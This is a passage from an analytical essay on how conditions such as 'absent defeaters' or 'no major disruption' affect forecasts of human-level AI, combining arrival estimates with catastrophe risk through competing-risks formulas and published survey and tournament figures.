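The moratorium is the hardest case to classify under the AI Impacts wording. Human scientific activity would continue in every other field, and a respondent who favored the moratorium might not call it a negative disruption. Suppose two researchers expect a ten-year ban to begin in the 2030s and think that HLMI would otherwise arrive in 2045. One reads the instruction as ruling out the ban and answers 2045, while the other reads it as ruling out only disasters and answers 2055. Readers can't tell from the published median how many respondents chose each interpretation.

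A war could destroy the few factories that make the most advanced chips and leave nearly all the world's laboratories standing, so a literal-minded respondent might say that science had continued. Most people would probably still count a war on that scale as a major disruption.

The AI Futures Project's November forecast has a narrower gap. It assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A missile strike on a chip factory would slow AI as effectively as a law, but it would count as a deliberate slowdown only if the attacker meant to hold back a rival's AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues presumably meant to exclude wars and extinction too. The gap matters little for a date as near as 2027, because there is so little time for a war to break out.

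The essay on Edge can use a narrow condition because it gives no date. It claims only that people will build superhuman machines one day, so a war or a ban that ends after ten years would not make it wrong. But it also implies that no collapse or prohibition could be permanent while people survive, which is a much bolder claim than Chalmers makes. A forecaster who names a year needs a broader condition, because even a temporary interruption can make the date wrong.

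### Does the qualifier empty the claim?

One worry is that a forecaster who excludes enough possible obstacles can never be wrong. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci raised it on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), the day after he heard Chalmers present the argument in New York. When an audience member asked what a defeater was, Chalmers, by Pigliucci's account, answered that it was pretty much anything humans or nature could throw at the development of AI. Pigliucci objected that without a classification of defeaters, the argument amounts to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)."

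Chalmers's paper from the next year contains the classification and answers the objection. He writes that the conclusion would be close to trivial if anything that prevents superintelligence counted as a defeater. Under his narrower definition, a defeater must keep intelligent systems from using an ability they have. The argument fails without any defeater if they lack the ability, for example because the brain depends on some process that no machine can reproduce, or because the gains shrink with each generation of machines. Thorstad's objection that good ideas become harder to find is of this kind, so avoiding catastrophe would not answer it.

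Pigliucci's objection therefore works against the lecture as he reports it, but not against the paper. The qualifier makes the paper's claim harder to refute, but the time scale does so far more, because nobody alive today will see whether a prediction about the next few centuries fails.

Excluding certain events from a dated forecast is harmless if people can tell whether those events happened without looking at whether the machine arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of human-level machines by 2040, provided there is no major war and no ban, and no such machine exists when 2041 begins. If the laboratories stayed open and well funded throughout, the forecast has done badly. If a war destroyed the chip factories in 2032, the forecast is void and should count as neither a success nor a failure. Anyone can check which happened from the history of the 2030s.

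Pigliucci's worry applies again to disinclination. Suppose instead that progress stalls around 2033, investors lose patience, and by 2036 hardly anyone is still trying. The forecaster could say the forecast is void because loss of interest is a defeater. A critic could reply that people lost interest because the problem was too hard, which the forecaster had denied. By Chalmers's definition, the critic is right if researchers lacked the ability to build the machine, and the forecaster is right if they had it and gave up. But nobody can observe an unused ability, and an optimist can always claim that ten more years of funding would have been enough. Someone who had predicted human-level machines in the 1960s could have made this excuse after 1973, when experts largely stopped discussing them as a medium-term possibility.

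Shortages raise the same difficulty. Chalmers concedes in a footnote that there is a blurry line between circumstances that keep people from using an ability and circumstances that show they never had it, and he gives resource limits as an example. He thought this would not matter much for his purposes, but it matters a good deal for a forecast with a date. If the necessary training run turned out to cost more than the world produces in a year, a forecaster could call this a shortage of resources and avoid counting the forecast as wrong, even though AI had proved too expensive.

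A forecaster can avoid most of this by excluding only causes that come from outside the research, and by naming them in advance. For example, anyone could check the condition "No war or law closes the leading laboratories for more than a year." If machines miss the forecast date because interest fades after disappointing results or because costs prove too high, the forecast should count as wrong. The AI Impacts instruction comes fairly close to this standard because it leaves respondents to allow for every technical obstacle, but people could disagree about whether "major" covers a moderate recession or a regional war.

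Good's 1959 guess rested on a condition that excluded too much. He expected a really useful artificial brain in about 20 years, and no later than 1989, on the condition that somebody would build one within a hundred years. That condition excludes every future in which the machine takes longer than a century, including those in which it is too difficult to build. If the machine had not come by 1989, his guess could be proved wrong only if somebody built one by 2059. If nobody did, the condition would fail and the guess would be void.

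### Prinz's objection and the reply

A condition can make a forecast less useful even when it excludes only what it should. The philosopher Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, calls Chalmers's argument "compellingly simple" but complains that it proves both too much and too little. Because the likelihood of superintelligence depends on the likelihood of defeaters, an argument that sets defeaters aside can't show that superintelligence is likely. Prinz has two reasons for suspecting that something will intervene.

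One is ordinary. Disease, environmental destruction or weapons may destroy humanity before it can build such machines.

The other is much stranger, and relies on Bostrom's *simulation argument*. If civilizations tend to develop superintelligence, they will have enough computing power to run enormous numbers of simulated worlds. Simulated people will then far outnumber the rest, so people who can't tell which they are should conclude that they are probably simulated, in a world run by somebody else's superintelligence. If they came close to building their own, it might threaten the simulation's creators, who would probably destroy the simulated world first. So the more likely superintelligence is in general, the more confidently one can predict a catastrophe that prevents it here. Awret summarizes this as a dilemma: either we are already simulated and the singularity has happened, or we are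 not and it never will. Prinz thinks that we are doomed in both cases but have nothing to worry about.

In his reply to the commentators, Chalmers expresses some sympathy for the simulation argument but disputes the prediction that our creators would destroy us. He compares them to scientists who leave a program running overnight. They would run millions of worlds at a time, watch almost none of them, and collect statistics at the end. He thinks a simulated superintelligence is most dangerous to creators who observe it, because observation gives it a way to influence them. The creators could make an unobserved world safe by other means, and would have little reason to destroy it. Both his account and the prediction he disputes are guesses about how unknown beings would behave.

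He addresses the ordinary dangers in one sentence, writing that we may or may not destroy ourselves but that he is "happy enough with the limited conclusion" that there will be a singularity absent defeaters.

This concedes Prinz's main point. A reader could consistently accept all of Chalmers's premises and still think superintelligence very unlikely, because they believe nuclear war is almost certain to end civilization this century. The limited conclusion is still useful because, as Chalmers says in the original paper, nothing about AI itself can settle whether there will be a disaster, so people have to estimate that chance on other grounds. Computer scientists have no special knowledge of nuclear strategy, and it makes sense to ask each kind of expert about their own subject. The mistake is to treat the limited conclusion as a forecast without also estimating the chance of disaster.

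Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, and he stated this estimate without the qualifier "absent defeaters" that he attached to his argument. Taken literally, the estimate implies that the chance of a disaster, a ban or anything else preventing human-level AI until then is less than one half.

A high risk of catastrophe would not make the subject unimportant. Another commentator, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, thought that environmental catastrophe and nuclear war deserved attention instead. Chalmers replied that even a 1% chance of a singularity within the next century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it, and that millions could still think about the environment.

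### Stopping on purpose

The older writers mostly agreed that people would not choose to stop. Chalmers discussed with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the armed forces or another part of the government might prevent the development of machines more intelligent than people, given the risks. He reported a consensus that the government would not, because a ban at home would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. He thought an arms race might follow once governments understood what was at stake.

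Muehlhauser and Goertzel disagreed about much in AI, but in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (January 2012) they agreed that people are "unlikely to voluntarily halt technological progress". This was one of their reasons for thinking humanity was on a risky course, along with the destructive power of technology and the frequency of human stupidity. If they were right, the chances of different interruptions are connected, because unwillingness to stop makes a moratorium less likely but a disaster more likely. Showing that nobody will agree to a ban is therefore not enough to justify a lower estimate of the total risk of interruption.

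The West Point argument is strongest against a country acting alone. It is weaker against an agreement that binds every country able to build the machines, provided each can check that the others comply. Nuclear weapons are also weaker evidence than Muehlhauser suggested, since states have dismantled most of the warheads they had in the 1980s. But those reductions came decades after the first bomb, so allowing for them would not have improved a forecast of its date. Restrictions on AI that come after human-level machines would likewise not affect forecasts of when those machines will arrive.

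People may also want to stop for reasons other than their own safety. In 2004 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban on creating artificial minds, for the sake of the minds themselves. He thought the first ones would inevitably be badly designed and might suffer enormously in ways their makers could neither predict nor recognize. Better safety engineering would not remove this reason for a ban, so a forecaster who expects opposition to fade once AI is demonstrably under control may be wrong.

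How much a halt changes a forecast depends on how long it lasts and who takes part. Suppose the leading company stops training its largest models for two weeks because it wants better safeguards. If AI abilities double every four months, two weeks is about a ninth of a doubling. The halt delays human-level machines by two weeks at most, and by less if competitors keep working. That is not a major disruption of science, so the condition in the AI Impacts survey still holds. Read strictly, the AI Futures Project's assumption fails, because the company deliberately slowed its work. But it makes more sense to add two weeks to the forecast date and keep scoring the forecast than to discard it.

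If every leading developer stopped for a year, progress would fall three doublings behind, and the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would move to 2028. That delay is large compared with the disagreements between the AI Futures Project and its critics, but it would barely show in a survey distribution that runs from 2031 at the 20% point to 2110 at the 80% point. The assumption that development won't slow down therefore matters much more to a near-term forecast than to a distant one.

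A ten-year moratorium may delay human-level AI by less than ten years. If it banned only large training runs, researchers could keep looking for better algorithms, and chips could keep getting cheaper. Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every two and a half years. At that rate, a developer who resumed after ten years could buy 16 times as much computation with the same money, and the first new models would be far more capable than the last ones before the ban. But AI companies are among the chip industry's best customers, and prices would probably fall more slowly without them. If the ban also covered research on algorithms, the delay would be closer to ten years, and laboratories would need more time to rebuild their teams.

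Chalmers thought people might turn against the effort as it nears success. If they do, the AI Futures Project's assumption will be most likely to fail when its forecast looks most accurate. If AI systems are about to take over AI research in 2027, their progress will be obvious in the months before, when governments and companies will have the strongest reason to intervene. The 22 researchers who warned of an intelligence explosion in September 2026 included senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, and they asked governments to prepare. If governments responded by slowing the work, the machines would arrive later than forecast, though the forecasters might have been wrong only about what people would do.

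## Combining an arrival forecast with a risk of catastrophe

A forecast that assumes research will survive can be made unconditional by accounting for the chance that it won't. In the bridge example, the danger was a single decision by a new council, so one multiplication was enough. But a war or a pandemic could happen in any year, and it would prevent the machines only if it happened before they arrived. Statisticians call events *competing risks* when the first to occur can prevent the others. The formulas they use for patients who might die of any of several diseases also work here.

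### The formula

Let *a* be the hazard rate of arrival and *c* the hazard rate of a catastrophe that ends AI research for good, both per year. Suppose for now that both rates stay constant and that neither affects the other.

The chance that neither event has happened by year *t* is e^(−(*a*+*c*)*t*). For the machines to arrive first, and to arrive around year *t*, both events must have held off until then and the machines must come at that moment, which has a probability proportional to *a* × e^(−(*a*+*c*)*t*). Adding this up over every moment from now until year *T* gives the chance that the machines have arrived by *T*:

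*a*/(*a* + *c*) × (1 − e^(−(*a*+*c*)*T*)).

The term in brackets is the chance that one of the two events has happened by year *T*, and the fraction in front is the chance that this event was the arrival of the machines rather than the catastrophe. As *T* grows, the term in brackets approaches 1, so the chance that the machines ever arrive is *a*/(*a* + *c*).

The arrival rate *a* can be found from a median date alone. If the rate is constant and there are no catastrophes, the chance of arrival reaches 50% after 0.693/*a* years. AI Impacts' newest survey round has medians of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2098 for full automation of labor (FAOL), which are 16 and 72 years after 2026. These give arrival rates of 0.043 and 0.0096 a year. The table combines each with catastrophe rates of 0.1% and 1% a year.

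| Median wait without catastrophes | Catastrophe rate | Machines arrive first | Arrived by the old median year | New median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 years | 0.1% a year | 98% | 49.6% | 2 months later |
| 16 years | 1% a year | 81% | 46.6% | 2 years later |
| 72 years | 0.1% a year | 91% | 48.4% | 3½ years later |
| 72 years | 1% a year | 49% | 37.1% | none |

Even the higher catastrophe rate takes less than four percentage points off the near forecast's chance of HLMI by 2042, far less than the effect of asking the survey question in a different form. For a forecast that HLMI will arrive next year, a 1% risk removes at most about a hundredth of the probability. But under the higher rate, the distant forecast's probability never reaches 50%, so it no longer has a median date.

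This is because a longer wait gives a catastrophe more time to come first. As long as *c* is small, the chance that the machines never arrive is roughly *c* times the average wait. At a constant arrival rate, the average wait is 1/*a*, which is 23 years in the near case and 104 in the distant one. These averages are higher than the medians because a few very late arrivals pull them up.

The 72-year case is only an illustration. Some FAOL respondents may have already allowed for disasters, in which case applying a catastrophe rate to their answers would count the same risk twice.

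Published estimates of catastrophe usually cover a long period, not a single year. If the chance over *n* years is *P*, the constant yearly rate is −ln(1 − *P*)/*n*. For example, Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asked Metaculus users whether a fall of that size would happen within any five-year period. In August 2025 the community forecast was 35%, or about 0.6% a year. That rate is between the two in the table, although a disaster on that scale wouldn't necessarily end AI research.

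### Forecasts with a long tail

Few forecasters believe in a constant arrival rate, but another method works for a forecast of any shape. It multiplies the probability that the machines arrive in each year by the chance that research has survived until then, and adds up the results. If a forecast made in 2026 gives 2040 a probability of 3%, and the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, research has an 87% chance of lasting that long, so 2040 contributes 2.6 percentage points to the total.

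The shape of a forecast can matter as much as its median. AI Impacts' 2023 survey had a median 24 years away, and with *c* at 1% the constant-rate formula gives a 74% chance that the machines arrive before a catastrophe. But the survey's curve reaches 20% after eight years and 80% only after 87, while a constant rate with the same median would reach 80% after 56. If the probability rises evenly between the survey's points, the year-by-year method gives between 62% and 71%, depending on how late the last fifth of the probability falls. The survey puts more probability on distant dates, which leaves more time for a catastrophe to come first, so using only the median underestimates how much the forecast depends on survival.

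### Disasters that only delay research

The formula treats every catastrophe as final. Suppose instead that a disaster, again with a rate of 1% a year, stops research for ten years, after which work resumes where it left off, and that this happens at most once. With a median wait of 16 years, the three cases compare as follows:

| | Arrived by year 16 | Arrived by year 50 | Ever arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
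| No disaster | 50% | 89% | 100% |
| One possible ten-year stop | 47.3% | 86% | 100% |
| A disaster ends research | 46.6% | 76% | 81% |

Whether the disaster is temporary or permanent barely changes the chance that machines match people by year 16, because a ten-year stop takes up most of that time. By year 50, a temporary stop lowers the chance by three percentage points and a permanent one by 13. The chance that machines ever match people depends only on the much smaller risk that research never resumes.

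### The LEAP forecast

The LEAP panel's experts made a two-part forecast that resembles the formula but divides the future differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked them in April and May 2026 for the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of the human labor. The median expert gave 80%. If this happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

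The chance that AGI arrives by a certain year is the chance that it arrives before 2100 at all, multiplied by the chance that it comes by that year if it does:

- by 2039, 0.8 × 25% = 20%;
- by 2050, 0.8 × 50% = 40%;
- by 2065, 0.8 × 75% = 60%.

The unconditional median is therefore about 2057, so quoting only "2050" makes the forecast seem seven years earlier than it is. These products are approximate because the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

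Unlike the AI Impacts survey, LEAP asked experts to suppose only that AGI arrives before 2100, not that nothing goes wrong on the way. A war that delayed AGI from 2045 to 2060 would still fit that supposition, so an expert who fears such a war should give later years. The 40% already allows for disasters, so applying a catastrophe rate to it would count them twice.

The missing 20% covers every future in which the panel does not agree by 2100 that AGI exists, so it is not the experts' estimate of catastrophe. AGI might prove too difficult to build, arrive in 2110, or cost six times as much as a person. Governments might ban it. Machines might fall short in a single occupation, or the panelists might disagree about whether they do.

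In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel's median expert thought that if AI progresses rapidly, there is a 15% chance of a disaster by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In that scenario AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030, so most of these disasters would come after AGI and can't explain its absence. If progress to 2030 is slow, the experts gave a 2% chance of such a disaster caused by AI and thought AI would account for roughly 30% of the total risk, which suggests a total of very roughly 7%. Even if all of these disasters ended AI research permanently, they would explain only about a third of the missing 20%.

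Medical statisticians use the same two-part product for patients who may die of different causes. One criticism of this method, noted in *Smooth semi‐nonparametric (SNP) estimation of the cumulative incidence function*, is that a study provides little information about how many patients will eventually die of each cause if it ends long before most of the events could have happened. The 80% figure has the same weakness, since it covers developments up to 2100 and the evidence stops in 2026.

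### Ten factors and a 0.4% chance

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the best-known forecast that explicitly includes the risk of disasters. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered it in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 much higher, at between 10% and 45%. Both men worked in the field, Ari Allyn-Feuer on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders as a research engineer at OpenAI.

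Their target is demanding. *Transformative AGI* must do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and they took the contest to require deployment on a large scale by 2043. They estimated ten probabilities, each on the supposition that the earlier steps had succeeded, and repeated the exercise for 2100:

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% |
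| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| A massive increase in chips and electric power | 46% | 99% |
| *Technical steps multiplied* | *1.06%* | *57%* |
| No derailment by human regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
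| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% | 98% |
| *Derailment steps multiplied* | *38%* | *72%* |
| **All steps multiplied** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The paper's estimates imply a 62% chance that at least one of the five derailments pushes transformative AGI past 2043. Yet removing all five raises the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 only from 0.4% to 1.06%, while removing the five technical steps instead would raise it to 38%. AI Impacts' 2023 survey curve, which assumes undisrupted science, gives HLMI a chance of about 42% by 2043. Some of the gap between 42% and 1.06% arises because the paper's forecast also requires deployment, but war and disease explain none of it, since both figures already exclude them.

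Most of it comes from judgments about technology, and the lowest figure, 16% for running costs, depends on how much computation the brain performs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, between 100,000 and a million times Carlsmith's central figure. They allowed for machines that need anywhere from 10,000 times less computation than the brain to 10,000 times more, but expected hardware to improve no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years. If Carlsmith is nearer the truth, the 16% is much too low. But even raising it to 100% would bring the total to only 2.5%, so the other steps matter as well.

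Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their derailment figures on hazard rates. Six superforecasters had given a 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years. Assuming a constant risk, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extended that to a 36% chance over 15 years (1 − 0.86³). Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and they thought an invasion would cut off the supply to AI developers for years. After considering other forecasts, they settled on a 40% chance of severe war and a 75% chance that such a war would delay the machines past the deadline, which gives a 30% chance of derailment by war. For a depression, they assumed a risk of 0.5% a year, or about 10% over 20 years, and thought half of depressions would delay the machines past the deadline.

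The derailments matter less for 2100 than for 2043. The first table shows the opposite pattern because permanent dangers accumulate with time. A 62% chance of derailment over 20 years is nearly 5% a year, while a 28% chance over 77 years is about 0.4% a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count any delay that misses the deadline. They expected transformative AGI, if it came by 2043 at all, to come in the last few years, when even a short interruption would push it past the deadline. By 2100, research would have had decades to recover, so only a lasting inability or unwillingness to build the machines would count.

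### The trouble with multiplying many steps

Multiplying ten probabilities below 100% tends to give a small number, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out. Yudkowsky named the misuse of this procedure the *multiple-stage fallacy*. They give the example of the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2% because he would have to get through six stages with a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who has survived five stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chance at the sixth is higher than 50%.

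Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one is conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded. If five technical steps each look 50% likely today and are unrelated, the chance of all five is about 3%. If they all depend entirely on the same advance, the chance is 50%, because once the first step succeeds, the other four are certain. The steps in the paper lie between these extremes. A world that has algorithms for transformative AGI probably also has better software for robots, cheaper computation per task and investors eager to pay for chip factories.

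Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had already said that they allowed for this. Their 46% for chips and power assumes that the earlier steps succeed, and would be much lower without that assumption. They also offered their 41% for 2100 as proof that the method can produce a high number when there is more time. That answers the charge that the method is a trick, but it doesn't show that the numbers for 2043 are high enough. Whether they are depends largely on whether early AI would speed up the remaining steps, which is the dispute about feedback and can't be settled by a rule about multiplication. They thought early AI would not speed up those steps much, because steam engines, electricity and computers had all helped to produce more of themselves without an explosion in growth.

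In online discussion after the paper appeared, critics pointed to particular numbers that didn't seem to reflect the condition. The war estimate relies on Taiwan's dominance of chip-making, but the step before it assumes that chip production has grown massively, presumably with some of the new factories elsewhere. The authors accepted that their odds of derailment by an invasion might therefore be too high.

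Another objection was that if the five technical steps have already happened by 2043, they probably happened only just in time, leaving little time for a war to prevent them. The authors explained that they meant to multiply the chance of success without derailments by the chance of no derailment in a world that was otherwise on course. That makes sense, and the conversions earlier in this section work the same way. But the paper sometimes mixes the two readings by assuming that an early, expensive AGI already exists when it estimates a derailment, for example when it raises the risk of engineered pandemics.

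The most damaging objection was that the model includes shocks that slow AI but gives no separate probability to shocks that speed it up. An international race might bring enormous public funding, an investment boom might do the same, or an expensive early AGI might make the breakthroughs needed for a cheap one. Suppose each of these has a 5% chance of enabling a world that would otherwise miss the 2043 deadline to meet it. Then 14% of those worlds meet it, and the total rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, the total rises to about 3%, because an estimate as low as 0.4% can be smaller than the probability of a single unlikely event the model omits. This calculation somewhat overstates the effect of these shocks relative to those that slow AI, since a world that is on course may have only months to spare, while one that is off course may need to gain decades. The authors conceded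 that including such shocks was very reasonable and gives much higher numbers.

### When progress in AI raises the risk of war

The formula for *a* and *c* assumes that the two risks are independent, but there are good reasons to doubt this. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagine that once an American company is close to AGI, Russia's exports, military power and standing might all be about to collapse, and attacking might seem less dangerous than waiting. They leaned toward a risk of about 30% for an invasion of Taiwan and 10% for a global war. The two may overlap, but they raised their combined estimate to 40%, partly because successful AI would add to the incentive to fight.

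Such a link weakens the rule that near forecasts hardly depend on survival. Suppose that in each of the last five years before the machines arrive, there is a 4% chance that a war over AI ends the research for good. However soon the machines arrive, those five years come first, and the chance of getting through them without such a war is 0.96⁵, or 82%. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the chance that the machines arrive before a catastrophe falls from 98% to about 80% when the median is 16 years away, and from 91% to about 74% when it is 72 years away.

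A race may also bring the machines sooner, which makes them more likely to arrive before a catastrophe. Suppose the arrival rate is equally likely to be 8% or 2% a year, and the catastrophe rate equally likely to be 1.8% or 0.2%. If the two rates are unrelated, the machines arrive first in 81% of cases. If fast progress always goes with high danger, as in an arms race, the figure rises to 86%, because the danger is highest when the wait is shortest. If slow progress always goes with high danger, for instance because hostile, unstable governments also fund research badly, it drops to 75%. The average rates are the same in all three scenarios, so correcting a forecast requires knowing how arrival and catastrophe are connected, not just that they are.

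Past data cannot show, even in principle, how likely machines would be to match human minds if catastrophes were impossible. For example, records of 1,000 civilizations over a decade might show that machines matched the inhabitants' minds in 300, a catastrophe ended research first in 100, and neither happened in 600. If all 100 ruined civilizations would otherwise have succeeded within the decade, the success rate without catastrophes would be 40%. If none of them would have, it would be 30%. If the chances of success and catastrophe were independent and constant over the decade, it would be about 32%. The records would be identical in all three cases, because nobody can observe what the ruined civilizations would have done without the catastrophe.

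The statistician Tsiatis proved this in general in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (1975). He imagined an animal exposed to several causes of death, each with its own *potential* time of death, the age at which that cause would kill the animal if no other did. An observer sees only the earliest of these times and its cause. Tsiatis showed that for any such data, some set of independent risks would produce exactly the same data. A good fit between the records and a model that assumes independent risks is therefore no evidence that the risks are independent.

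The error from assuming independence can be large. In one of his examples, the animals that would survive one disease longest tend to die soonest from the other. If only the first disease existed, 37% of the animals would live to age 10. Someone with perfect data on actual deaths who assumed independence would calculate 14%.

The data do provide limits. *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, by Bedford and Meilijson, describes bounds that the statistician Peterson had worked out earlier. In the example of the civilizations, these are the 30% and the 40%. The bounds are close together when catastrophes are rare and far apart when they are common. Extra information can sometimes show more than these limits. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which measured differences between the subjects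 reveal how the risks are related. A medical researcher can compare thousands of patients who differ in age or blood pressure, but a forecaster has only one civilization, which has so far neither built the machines nor been destroyed.

The link also makes the survival condition ambiguous. A respondent told to "assume science continues undisrupted" might picture the world as it is, including its races, but without the wars. Another might infer from the absence of war that the great powers had cooperated and slowed down, and so give a later date. If the risks were independent, both would give the same answer. AI Impacts' instruction doesn't specify which interpretation to use.

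Forecasters have to rely on their judgment about causes. LEAP's experts evidently see some connection between the pace of AI progress and catastrophe, since the Forecasting Research Institute reports that their median estimate of the chance of an AI-related disaster by 2100 is 10% if progress to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Those figures are little help in judging whether war will stop the research, because in the rapid scenario the machines have largely arrived by 2030, and the experts mostly fear what happens afterward.

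## How likely a catastrophe is to stop or delay the research

A forecaster needs an estimate of the catastrophe rate regardless of how AI progress and catastrophe are linked, and the examples so far have assumed 0.1% or 1% a year. Geological records, Cold War history and large surveys of experts help narrow the range. Excluding disasters that AI might cause, the estimates are roughly 0.1% a year for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and much lower for one that ends research forever. A war that delays research by a few years is far more likely.

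| Outcome | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | The machines never arrive |
| Collapse without recovery | People survive, but the machines never arrive |
| Collapse with recovery | Arrival moves back by decades or centuries |
| A shock, such as a war that closes chip factories | Arrival moves back by months or years |

Published estimates don't fit these rows neatly because most of them count deaths. A plague could kill a tenth of humanity without damaging any laboratories, while a short war could kill far fewer people but destroy the factories that AI depends on.

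### The 2022 tournament and Ord's estimates

The fullest set of estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the experts studied one danger, such as nuclear weapons, and others studied extinction in general. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and once more after reading another team's arguments. Because nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, the tournament rewarded participants for correctly guessing each other's answers about distant dates, according to Hadshar, who summarized part of the results for the institute.

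A *catastrophe* in the tournament kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and *extinction* includes any fall in the population below 5,000. The philosopher Toby Ord had already published estimates of his own in *The Precipice* (2020). He gave the chance of an *existential catastrophe* over about a century, which covers extinction, a collapse without recovery and a permanent dystopia. The table sets his figures beside the tournament's medians for 2100, which come from Hadshar, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* and from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

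| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Existential catastrophe: Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | – | 0.0043% | – | 0.01% |

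The nuclear experts' 8% works out to 0.11% a year, or about one chance in 900, if the risk is spread evenly over 78 years. Ord's 3.3% for engineered pathogens, spread evenly over a century, is 0.034% a year, or about one in 3,000. An even spread fits the nuclear experts' answers well, since their estimates of 1% by 2030 and 3.4% by 2050 give almost the same yearly rate.

The catastrophe columns add up to about 6% for the superforecasters and 12% for the experts, or 0.08% and 0.16% a year. The totals for extinction are about 0.09% and 1.6% over the whole period.

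Ord also considered dangers that the table omits, which Michael Aird lists in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. Ord gave odds of one in 1,000 each for climate change and other environmental damage, one in 50 for a group that includes dystopias and nanotechnology, and one in 30 for dangers that nobody has foreseen. With these, his figures for everything except AI come to about 9% in a century, or 0.09% a year. More than half of that comes from the last two categories, which are the vaguest, and a dystopia might not stop AI research.

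These numbers are all estimates rather than measurements. Ord wrote that each of his could easily be three times too high or too low, and Aird thought even that margin sounded too confident. Kattan, in *Extinction risks and resilience*, warns that putting numbers on the subject doesn't mean they come from a reliable statistical analysis.

The tournament's expert groups were small. Only 13 nuclear experts gave final forecasts, and only seven experts on biological risk answered the closing survey. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. Because that movement has long campaigned about extinction, people who already worried about it were probably overrepresented among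 the experts.

Tiny probabilities are also hard to express. In a parallel survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") put the chance of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format affected the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested this.

Track records don't settle which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 short-range questions whose answers are now known. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy on those questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-range risk. The superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Their very low estimates of extinction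 risk could also be too low.

### Asteroids, volcanoes and the survival record

Natural disasters are the best-understood danger, because they leave traces in rock and astronomers can look for some of them in advance. According to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), five mass extinctions in the last 500 million years each destroyed more than three quarters of all species. Enormous lava flows, which occur only once every 20 to 30 million years, probably contributed to three of them. An asteroid ten kilometers wide is the leading suspect for the extinction 66 million years ago. Astronomers have now tracked 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometer across, and Ord puts the chance that one hits Earth in the next century at 1 in 120,000. *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)* adds that they have probably found every asteroid wider than ten kilometers, and that none of those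 will hit this century.

The record of large eruptions is much poorer. Toba, in Indonesia, erupted 74,000 years ago, and estimates of how often eruptions on that scale occur range from once in 60,000 years to once in six million. In his list of corrections to The Precipice, Ord changes the book's central estimate from one such eruption in 80,000 years to one in 800,000, or a chance of 1 in 8,000 per century.

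A separate argument covers all natural dangers at once, including unknown ones. The genus *Homo* has existed for about two million years. If natural causes had a one in 870,000 chance of wiping it out each year, it would have had only about a 10% chance of lasting that long, and a higher risk would make its survival even less likely. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in 2019 to conclude that the yearly risk is below one in 870,000. That limit is about 0.01% per century, the same as Ord's figure.

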